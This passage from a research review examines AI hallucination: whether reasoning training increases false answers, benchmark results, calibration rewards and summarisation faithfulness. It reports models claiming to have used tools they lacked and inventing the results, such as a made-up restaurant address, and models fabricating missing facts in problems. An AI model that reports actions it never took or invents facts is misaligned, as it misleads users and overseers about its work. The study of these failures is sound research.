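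MiMo-7B-RL-Zero did worst, with its accuracy on TriviaQA falling from 45.4% to 15.5%. The researchers noticed that some models trained by one method alone kept rewording the same mistaken reasoning, and that those trained only by reinforcement learning often gave an answer that did not match their own reasoning. A model that works out "Brunei" and then answers "Malaysia", for example, has not forgotten the fact. The Times had quoted Laura Perez-Beltrachini of the University of Edinburgh, who suggested that training on one task makes a model forget others. Yao and colleagues examined how much each method had changed the models' parameters and concluded that forgetting could not by itself explain the errors.

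Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from six pairs of models. Four of their reasoning models had learned from worked examples alone, so their poor results agree with the last row of the table. The conflicting result is for DeepSeek-R1, which hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3 on all three of their tests. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, HalluQA is similar, and in the part of HaluEval they used, the model picks the correct one of two answers. These tasks differ from recall, so R1 could well be worse at rejecting a plausible falsehood even if it is better at recalling an obscure date.

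To find the cause, Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had got right and R1 wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. But they did not include questions that R1 got right and V3 wrong, which might have shown reasoning steps preventing errors. In January 2026 the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still treated the effect of a complete training process as debated, with these two papers on opposite sides.

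According to Yu and colleagues, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more in long answers than the non-reasoning models chosen for comparison. But the models also differed in how much detail they gave, which complicates the comparison. Suppose one model makes 15 claims about a composer and gets one wrong, and another makes 30 and gets three wrong. The second has a higher error rate, 10% against 7%, but it also supplies 27 correct facts instead of 14, and its additional claims are probably about less familiar things. A fair test would ask both models for the same facts.

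### The same model, thinking more or less

Many open models let the user switch reasoning on or off, or limit its length, so researchers can test its effect on a single model without differences in training. Qwen3-32B answered 61.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly without reasoning and 65.1% with it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), by Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, also found that more reasoning helped a model recall facts. Although reasoning adds no knowledge, a model that cannot name a film's director straight away may recall the name after writing down the film's actors and year.

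The same habit can cause a model to answer wrongly if it writes down something false. Gekhman and colleagues found that answers were correct less often when the chain of thought contained a wrong fact. They compared traces on the same questions, but the model had produced the wrong facts itself, so an earlier problem in a trace may have led to both the wrong fact and the wrong answer. Measuring the harm would require inserting a false fact into some traces and a true one into others, then comparing the answers.

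An average gain can also hide new errors on questions that a model could already answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 with and without its thinking mode and found that accuracy rose overall, but some right answers became wrong. A four-point gain might mean that thinking corrected 40 answers in 1,000 and made none wrong, or that it corrected 80 and made 40 wrong. Yu and colleagues point out that the prompts and sampling settings differed between the two modes, which could have caused some of the changes. Answers also vary by chance, so the natural control is to run the model twice without thinking and count how many answers change.

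A model can know the separate facts and still answer wrongly, as Hu and colleagues' questions about similar scientists showed. *Composition Collapse* (2026), by Yu, Xing and colleagues, tests knowledge of facts separately from the ability to combine them. For example, a model might know when a treaty was signed and who was prime minister in each year of that decade, but still name the wrong prime minister when asked who signed it. Reasoning training may help most with errors of this kind, but the paper's comparisons between training methods are only correlational, so they cannot confirm this.

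Letting models think for longer isn't reliably better either. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long models could think about questions that require knowledge, and found that accuracy and hallucination both rose and fell as the limit increased, partly because the models became more or less willing to answer. A model that attempts more questions after thinking for longer will usually give more right answers and more wrong ones, much as o3 did.

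### Calls to tools that do not exist

The closest thing to a controlled experiment concerns a different kind of invention, involving tools. AI agents often work by calling tools, such as a calculator or a weather service, from a list in their instructions. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that needed a particular tool and then withheld it. The model had no tools in one condition and only an irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Each condition had 296 requests. One model was asked to look up a restaurant with a tool it didn't have. It claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

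The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. One copy had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and another called tools directly. The data, rewards and settings were otherwise the same. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses.

| Version of the model | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
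|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The shared data and rewards rule out many of the explanations for this contrast that complicate the comparisons above. In their abstract, Yin and colleagues write only that reasoning is "associated" with the rise, but elsewhere they claim that reasoning-focused reinforcement learning "inherently amplifies" it.

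Another possible explanation is that the reasoning copy hallucinated more because it had learned more thoroughly to always call a tool, not because of reasoning itself. Every training task supplied the tools it needed, so calling a tool was always right and the model never earned a reward for declining. The reasoning copy also learned far more from its training, since its reward rose by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other copy. The researchers could test this explanation by comparing the two copies at equal reward. They saved the reasoning copy every 100 steps, so they could measure its hallucination rate at the point where its reward was 0.28.

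Their second experiment partly addresses this objection. They trained the same starting model on school mathematics, without tools, and tool hallucination still rose as the model got better at mathematics. A habit learned from tool tasks therefore cannot be the only cause. But every mathematics problem in the set had an answer too, so the training may have taught the model to always produce one.

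Larger models showed a smaller effect in the same direction. With no tools available, DeepSeek-V3 hallucinated on 10.8% of requests and DeepSeek-R1 on 17.6%. The rate for Kimi-K2 rose from 1.0% to 4.4% in its reasoning version, or from about three requests to 13. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B made a difference of only four requests when there were no tools. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, but here the instructions for the two modes differed, and the reasoning instructions told the model to think and then call functions. The judge also counted any use of the irrelevant tool as a hallucination, although a model that tries a calculator on a weather question is misusing a real tool without inventing anything.

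To look for a cause, Yin and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after the mathematics training, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for requests involving tools, which suggests that training on one subject had disturbed the model's handling of another. Training on tool tasks, however, produced very high hallucination rates while shifting activations for tool requests and mathematics problems by similar amounts, so disturbance of subjects left out of training can't be the whole explanation.

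### The matched test

Yu and colleagues set out what a study would have to show to establish a trade-off between reasoning and truthfulness. One specified change has to improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability at the same time, with everything else held fixed. If ΔR is the change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability, both measured so that higher is better, the study must find that

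ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain and loss that would matter, chosen in advance. The statistical uncertainty also has to be small enough to exclude anything less. With both margins set at two points, a change that raised a model's mathematics score from 60% to 70% and lowered its factual accuracy from 50% to 49% would fail the test. If factual accuracy fell to 44%, and the plausible range for the fall ran from four to eight points, the change would pass, provided the gain in mathematics was just as well established.

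A comparison of training methods must use two versions that start from the same model and differ only in the feature under study. A comparison of thinking modes must use the same trained model and change no other settings. Neither a label such as "reasoning model" nor a longer chain of thought is evidence of better reasoning.

Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this standard, and none met it, even with the requirements for margins and statistics relaxed. Yao and colleagues' pairs fail because data, rewards and training methods vary together. Chen and colleagues compared different models whose answers differed in detail, and Gekhman and colleagues observed false facts in the traces instead of inserting them.

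This finding is about how researchers have designed their studies. Hardly anyone has run the matched comparison, so the finding offers little reassurance that accuracy doesn't fall. The standard also counts only harm that comes with better reasoning, so a training method that ruined a model's memory for facts without improving its mathematics would not qualify, even if many people used the model. The manuscript is unpublished. Its 58 sources are a selection, and the reviewers used titles to decide which of the later candidates to read first. Yu and colleagues say the causal question remains open.

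*The Reasoning Trap* comes closer to the standard than its place among the 58 suggests. Yu and colleagues treat it as evidence about failures of action, and it does measure calls to missing tools rather than false answers to factual questions. The mathematics experiment seems to meet most of the other conditions, with one starting model, one added course of training, and a measured improvement in reasoning. Whether it shows a trade-off depends largely on whether inventing a tool and its output counts as a loss of factual reliability. It surely does for a user who receives the address in Foodville. But the result may not carry over to questions such as when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, where no tool is missing and the model may simply know the answer. Running SimpleQA on the model versions the researchers have already saved would test this with little extra work.

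### Rewarding true steps

If the reward is the cause, developers can change it and keep the reasoning. Li and Ng analyse the usual scheme, which gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Only correct attempts update the model, making it more likely to repeat them. If the model gets a question right with probability p, the variance of the update divided by the square of its average is (1 − p)/p. This ratio is 1 for a question the model gets right half the time and 99 for one it gets right once in a hundred attempts, so training on hard questions is erratic.

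A model that is certain of a wrong answer gets no training signal, and a small chance of being right is nearly as bad in practice. If that chance is 0.001 and the model makes 16 attempts at each question, all 16 will be wrong 98% of the time. The common training method that Li and Ng describe scores each attempt against the average of its group, so the model learns nothing when all 16 scores are equal.

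This explains why training fails to remove some false beliefs, but not why it would add new ones, since the model was wrong to begin with. Li and Ng argue separately that a model has to keep trying varied answers to find rewarded ones, and that this variety produces more false statements. If so, reasoning models should contradict themselves more often when asked the same question again, which would be easy to check. A simpler explanation is the one Kalai and colleagues gave for benchmarks. The training reward for "I don't know" is zero, the same as for a wrong answer, and several studies have found that models decline to answer less often after such training.

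Li and Ng propose rewarding the reasoning as well as the final answer. Another language model compares each sentence in the chain of thought with a source such as Wikipedia, and scores it 1 if the source supports it, −1 if the source contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is added to the reward for the final answer. A correct answer reached through two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted earns 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. A wrong answer with four supported sentences earns 1, and a correct answer with only contradicted sentences earns 0. The method also reverses the training signal for individual sentences, so a false step counts against the model even when the answer is right.

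Li and Ng report that small Qwen and Llama models trained this way hallucinated less and did better at mathematics, so better reasoning probably doesn't have to make models of this size less truthful. A model can still raise the average by padding its reasoning with true but useless sentences. Chen and colleagues guard against a similar problem in long answers by rewarding detail and relevance as well as precision. Yu and colleagues add that fact checkers can miss an invalid inference between two true statements, and inference checkers can miss a false premise.

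Later work in this direction includes *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), by Nie, Deng and colleagues, which applies step-by-step rewards to small reasoning models, and a training method by Wang and colleagues for answers that thinking had made worse. None of this work isolates the effect of reasoning, because the new rewards change reasoning and truthfulness together.

Repairing a model afterwards seems to be harder. Yin and colleagues told their worst model to use only the tools on its list, and its hallucination rate with no tools fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered the reward on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. They conclude that such a loss is unavoidable, but two remedies tried on one small model are weak evidence for that. The repaired model was still better at its tasks than the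 original, and it still invented tools more often.

### An experiment to settle it

To settle the question, an experiment would train copies of one model on the same problems, for the same time, in four ways. Half the copies would reason before answering, and half would answer directly. Within each half, some copies would receive the usual reward, and others would receive a reward that scores a wrong answer below "I don't know". Each of the four groups would need several copies, because two runs of the same training can produce different models. If copies within a group differ by three points, a two-point gap between groups is weak evidence that the training method made a difference.

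Researchers would then test every copy on new mathematics problems and new factual questions, counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. They would also use versions saved during training to compare the groups at equal mathematical ability, which would avoid the ambiguity in Yin and colleagues' result. If the copies that reason give more wrong answers under both rewards, even when they answer the same share of questions, then learning to reason makes this model less truthful. If they do so only under the usual reward, the cause is the combination of reasoning with a reward for guessing, which developers can correct. Switching reasoning off in the finished copies would show whether the extra errors come from what the model learned in training or from the reasoning it does when answering.

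University researchers could run this on a seven-billion-parameter model, the size Yin and colleagues used. The result might not hold for the much larger models people now use, and only the developers of those models can train copies of them. A cheaper option would be for developers to save a large model at intervals during its reasoning training and publish how often each saved version answers correctly, answers wrongly or gives no answer. If OpenAI had done this with PersonQA for o3, the published figures would have shown whether false answers rose during that training or were already common before it began.

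## Can a model tell when it does not know?

A model can have a signal that it does not know the answer and still give one. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, from the decision to answer, check, ask for clarification or decline. Even a well-calibrated system may give an answer it should have withheld.

The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests that GPT-5-mini has a useful signal of when it does not know an answer. Under ordinary instructions, its definite answers were right 43% of the time. When told to guess, it answered nearly every question, but the share of all questions it got right rose only from 16% to about 21.5%. If its original answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the additional ones were right. The model had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, though in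 every hundred questions it also declined five or six that it would have got right.

### Measuring the spread of answers

One way to look for made-up answers is to ask a model the same question several times, because a made-up answer will probably change. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this into a measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

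They first sample several answers to a question, typically ten. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so that "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon" count as the same answer. The last step measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If five name Lyon, three Marseille and two Paris, H is 1.03, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. Without grouping by meaning, ten different wordings of "Lyon" would also score 2.30, even though they all give the same answer. This version only counts answers, so it works on closed models. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

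Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on open models from 2023, using questions from several areas, including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic. When a wrong answer and a right answer were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher entropy about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a version without grouping and 50% for chance. To check a biography, they split it into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer them afresh.

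Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats. A model that dates Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize to 1921 every time has an entropy of 0, the same as a model that always gives the correct date, 1911. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They claim to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and not false statements that the model learned from its training text.

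Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, which withholds an answer if two attempts disagree, gives a rough idea of how common repeated errors are. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check, as did two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined a third of the questions, so its remaining errors were probably ones it made more consistently. Some pairs of wrong answers will have agreed by chance, and more attempts would filter those out, but no number of attempts would filter out the rest.

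Semantic entropy can also wrongly flag correct answers. If a model is asked to name a novel by Dickens, ten correct answers may name six different books, which gives a high entropy even though none of them is wrong. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one, not counting the computation needed to compare them. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this computation by training a small classifier to predict the entropy from the model's activations, but even a perfect prediction would miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

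### Features for familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, for a signal of whether it knows an answer. They traced how the model produced particular answers using "features", patterns of activation that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, a group of features associated with being unable to answer is active from the start. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this group, so the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The invented name Michael Batkin leaves the group active, and the model replies to the same question that it has no definite record of him.

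To test whether these features caused the behaviour, the team artificially switched on the "known" features while asking about Batkin. The model then answered that he played chess. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had found similar features in Google's Gemma models. Manipulating them could also make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, so when the team asked for a paper he had written, it named a famous one on image recognition that he had no part in. The features respond to whether the subject is familiar, but a user usually wants one particular fact about it. On this account, invented details should be most common for people and places that are moderately familiar to a model. The model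 would also repeat a false claim it had learned about a very famous person, because the name would switch off the default whether or not the claim was true.

This evidence comes from a handful of prompts and one model. The team traced the steps in a simplified substitute for the model's network, and reported that the method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions are still good evidence that the model had a signal and used it, because changing the signal changed whether the model answered.

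### A test that rewards declining

AA-Omniscience measures how models act on whatever signal they have about whether they know an answer. Its questions cover six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the revised version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 may favour OpenAI's models.

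The models have no web access or other tools. Their instructions are to say so when they don't know an answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. This threshold is one setting of Kalai and colleagues' confidence-target rule.

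Under the grading instructions, a model that admits it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment, then suggests two philosophers it could have been, counts as having declined to answer. SimpleQA is stricter about hedged answers. But under the same instructions, a model that gives a software version as 1.5 instead of 1.5.0 is marked wrong, which raises its hallucination rate even though few people would call that a hallucination.

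At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, which Jackson and colleagues described as "only slightly above 0". The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* soon reported that Google's new model had scored 13. According to Jackson and colleagues, the best score had reached 33 by March 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44 by September (GPT-6 Astra). On 1 November, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54.

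The scores of 44 and 54 are not directly comparable because the benchmark changed in October. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and those it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna, while the original paper used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most models score lower on the new set, but Claude Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46. Carbon's eight-point lead over Fable 5.1 on the same questions is better evidence of progress than the ten-point difference between versions.

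### Knowing more or guessing less

A net score can rise because a model knows more or because it guesses less, and the table separates the two. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from rounded published figures, so they may be off by a point or more. The remainder combines abstentions and partly right answers.

| Model and date of listing | Question set | Right | Wrong | Remainder | Conditional hallucination rate | Net score |
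|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, Nov 2025 | v1 | 36% | ≈31% | ≈33% | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Mar 2026 | v1 | 56% | ≈40% | ≈4% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mar 2026 | v1 | 55% | ≈22% | ≈22% | 50% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | v1 | 57% | ≈37% | ≈6% | ≈86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Sep 2026 | v1 | 67% | ≈24% | ≈9% | ≈73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Nov 2026 | v1.1 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈10% | ≈69% | 46 |
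| Gemini 4 Carbon, Nov 2026 | v1.1 | ≈59% | ≈5% | ≈37% | 11% | 54 |

Most of the rise from 5 to 43 came from greater knowledge. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, the share of right answers rose by 31 points, while the share of wrong ones fell by only about seven. Fable 5.1 declines a smaller proportion of the questions it can't answer than 4.1 Opus did, as its conditional rate shows. By contrast, Jackson and colleagues list Gemini 3.1 Pro with almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro but little more than half as many wrong answers. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, yet they placed it 13 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

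Small movements mean little, since Gemini 3 Pro itself rose from 13 in The Decoder's report to 16 in the March listing.

The November figures for Fable 5.1 follow from its accuracy of 68% and its net score of 46. It must be wrong on about 22% of all questions, which is about 69% of the 32% it failed to get right. For Carbon, Artificial Analysis gives a net score of 54 and a rate of 11% wrong answers among the questions Carbon failed to get right. If a is Carbon's accuracy, then a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54, so a is about 59%, and Carbon is wrong on about 5% of all questions. When Carbon gives a definite answer, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1.

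Carbon's lead depends on the size of the penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggested that a later version might subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. On that scale, Fable 5.1 would score about 57 and Carbon about 56.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest conditional rate in November, at 4%. Voss's headline gave Carbon a rate of 4.2%, but Artificial Analysis lists 11% for Carbon, so the 4.2% may be Argon's. Argon was not among the top three on net score, so its net score was at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 48%. It therefore seems to avoid errors partly by declining to answer many questions.

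Tiny models can do this too. In September the lowest rate on the original set was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that probably knows very little. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported a rate of 22% for Grok 4.20 in March, then a record low, though the model scored nine points below the leaders on general ability.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with a low conditional rate suits systems with search even if it knows little, because an admission of ignorance can trigger a lookup where a confident guess would not. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a conditional rate of 26%.

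Artificial Analysis also includes the results in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of general ability, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the conditional rate 5%. Kalai and colleagues had asked for this kind of change to mainstream rankings. But under this formula, a model may gain nothing by answering more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.1 gave right answers to one more question in every hundred, which it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise by a point, adding 0.10 to its index. Its conditional rate would also rise, from 22 ÷ 32 to 22 ÷ 31, which would take off about 0.11 on these rounded figures. Replacing the conditional rate with the share of all questions answered wrongly would avoid the problem.

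### Questions that have no answer

AA-Omniscience contains only questions with known answers. Users also ask questions that can't be answered as posed, such as when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, or how long a journey takes when they haven't given the speed. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025), combines 20 datasets to test models on questions that a model should not answer directly, because nobody knows the answer, because the question leaves out needed information, rests on a false premise or has no objective answer, or because the model's information is out of date.

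Researchers tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer when they should. Careful instructions helped but did not solve the problem. The most discussed result was that reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training covers. The researchers had removed a necessary fact from some of these problems, and reasoning models often made one up and went on to give a solution.

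Because the team compared finished models, differences in data and training could explain part of the gap. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, by Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), comes closer to identifying the cause. They trained models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and found that the usual training could cut the refusal rate on unanswerable problems by more than 80%. When they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the model for recognising this, the models regained much of their tendency to refuse such problems, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. The improvement also carried over to factual questions.

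This fits the suggestion that Yin and colleagues' model made up tools after mathematics training because every problem in that training had an answer. Reasoning itself is not necessarily the cause, since the models trained on the mixed set also reasoned.

*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The March 2026 listing by Jackson and colleagues gives more recent results for many models with reasoning off and on. The table shows six of these models, chosen because their results changed in different directions when reasoning was turned on. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from other figures.

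| Model | Right, reasoning off → on | Wrong, off → on | Conditional rate, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 29% → 38% | 64% → 32% | 90% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% → 46% | 45% → 32% | 75% → 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% → 33% | 71% → 54% | 93% → 82% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24% → 31% | 60% → 61% | 80% → 89% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% → 34% | 37% → 42% | 48% → 65% |
| GLM-4.6 | 21% → 27% | 52% → 69% | 66% → 95% |

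All six models got more questions right with reasoning on. GPT-5.1 also halved its wrong answers, while GLM-4.6 almost entirely stopped declining to answer. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning setting from medium to its highest increased its right answers from 38% to 44%, but also increased its wrong answers from about 38% to 45%. These comparisons concern reasoning at the time of answering, so they do not overturn *AbstentionBench*'s result about training, but they make it hard to maintain that reasoning models as a class are worse at admitting ignorance. The differences between developers are much larger than any effect of reasoning common to all six models.

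### Training a model to report its confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to report doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), changes the reward so that the model also has to state how likely it is to be right. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

A wrong answer earns −0.81 when given with 90% confidence and −0.01 when given with 10% confidence. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². So the model does best by picking the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

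Other penalties for misplaced confidence can backfire. Suppose the reward subtracted a logarithmic penalty, which is also lowest on average when the model states its confidence honestly. An answer with a 20% chance of being right would then get an average reward of about −0.30 with honest confidence, while a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would get 0. The model would learn to give absurd answers to hard questions. An average reward of p² avoids this because it never falls as the chance of being right rises.

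The team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. After ordinary training, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. Training with the new reward reduced the gap to 3 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. On mathematics, the gap fell from 26 points to 10.

To decide which questions to decline, a model needs confidence that varies with the question as well as good calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Repeated errors are a problem here too, but training can help with them in a way that sampling can't. If a model is consistently wrong about a certain kind of question, the reward trains it to lower its confidence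 on that kind, even though its answers never vary.

*TruthRL* (2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times, gets it wrong 15 times and declines once. Under the usual reward, all 16 attempts score zero, so the model learns nothing. Under the new one, the average is −15/16, so declining scores above average and training makes it more likely. If the model had answered wrongly all 16 times, it would still learn nothing, so the method only works if the model already declines sometimes. Across four sets of factual questions, the researchers report 28.9% less hallucination than with the usual reward.

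### The cost in needless refusals

Even a perfectly calibrated model must sometimes withhold a right answer. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 90% chance of getting each of the first 40 right, a 40% chance on each of the next 30 and a 10% chance on each of the last 30. If it answers everything, it gets 51 right and 49 wrong on average. Under *TruthRL*'s reward, it should answer only the first 40, getting 36 right and 4 wrong, which avoids 45 errors but loses 15 right answers. If the penalty for a wrong answer were half a point, it should also answer the middle group, and would get 48 right and 22 wrong.

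A developer who trains a model with a single penalty for wrong answers decides for every user how confident the model must be before it answers. If the model instead states its confidence with each answer, users can set their own threshold, though this helps only if they take the number into account. For example, a hospital could hide any answer below 95%, and a quiz app could show every answer.

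Real models lose further right answers because their signals of uncertainty are imperfect, so they decline some questions they could have answered. This loss can be small, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3 Pro and only about one fewer right answer. But Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have known more, and the extra right answers would then hide some needless refusals.

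Gemini 4 Carbon's current score doesn't show how many right answers it gave up by not guessing. A second run with instructions to guess would measure this, as it did for GPT-5-mini. The model left about 37 of every 100 questions without a definite answer. If it got 65% right when guessing, up from 59%, it would have given up six right answers to avoid about 31 wrong ones. If it got 75% right, it would have given up 16 to avoid 21, and many users would think it too cautious.

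## Does giving the model sources cure the problem?

A model may be able to correctly answer a question it would otherwise decline if it can read a document the user supplies or pages it finds on the web. This works very well for short factual questions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right without the web. With search, it can reach 95.1%, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). The benefit is smaller when a model has to summarise a document or write a detailed answer with references.

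### Summarising a supplied document

The 2025 reports about reasoning models relied partly on Vectara's test of news summaries. In the current version, Vectara gives a model an article and tells it to summarise the passage in at most a fifth of the original length, using only the information in it and inferring nothing. The company's detection model, HHEM, then scores how well the article supports the summary, from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

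Because the rate is per summary, models that write longer summaries are at a disadvantage. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which help show when length might explain a difference in rates between models.

The rate also leaves out articles that a model declined to summarise. Vectara's list of the best 25 models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles, but declining even 5% can matter near the top. Suppose a model has a rate of 3.3% on the articles it summarises and declines the hardest 5%, on which it would have failed half the time. If it had summarised every article, its rate would have been about 5.6%.

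Vectara's *DeepSeek R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek V3* reports that DeepSeek-R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3% on Vectara's original set of 1,000 articles. The rate for V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, was less than a third of that, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*. Ofer Mendelevitch of Vectara told Semafor that reasoning alone was not the cause. He said that developers who train a model for one ability have to preserve its others, and that DeepSeek had not done this well enough. His explanation is plausible, but comparing two finished models cannot confirm it.

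In November 2025 Vectara replaced the articles because the leading models' scores had become too close for the test to distinguish between them. The new set has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, including a manual on how a chip's pins determine the way a device starts up. Hallucination rates rose, as Vectara expected, and were higher for complex articles and longer ones. A rise in a model's published rate when the set changed therefore does not necessarily mean that the model had become worse.

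When the new set launched, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These figures describe late 2025, and developers have since released successors to these models.

These results make reasoning models look worse at keeping to a document, but results from another judge, FaithJudge, were mixed. FaithJudge, also connected with Vectara, is a language model that is given examples of mistakes people have marked in summaries before it grades new ones. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for an updated DeepSeek-R1, all reasoning models, and 15.9% for GPT-4o, which is not one. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, had a rate of 12.5%, slightly worse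 than the 11.9% of GPT-4.1, which does not reason. Neither list compares models that differ only in reasoning, so neither shows whether reasoning generally makes models better or worse at keeping to a document.

Vectara also sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it benefits when customers worry about them. Its measurements may still be right, but outsiders cannot rerun the test because the articles are private.

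### Additions from the model's own knowledge

Many of the errors models make when given a source add to it rather than contradict it. Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* describes giving R1 a two-sentence text about the television show *Weekly Idol*, which named its two hosts. R1 called the show "a South Korean television show", which is true, but the text did not mention a country. Vectara classes the addition as "benign", meaning that readers would accept or even welcome it, and suggests that R1 may be "overhelping".

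Such additions are likely because a model chooses each word using both the supplied document and the associations it learned in training. "South Korean" probably appeared near the show's name many times in the training text. An instruction to use only the passage has to outweigh those associations, and later training can make this harder if the people who rate answers prefer fuller ones.

Fan and colleagues therefore argue that tests based on supplied documents partly measure how well a model follows instructions. If a model scores low because it added true information that wasn't in the documents, the score exaggerates the problem for someone who only wants to know what *Weekly Idol* is.

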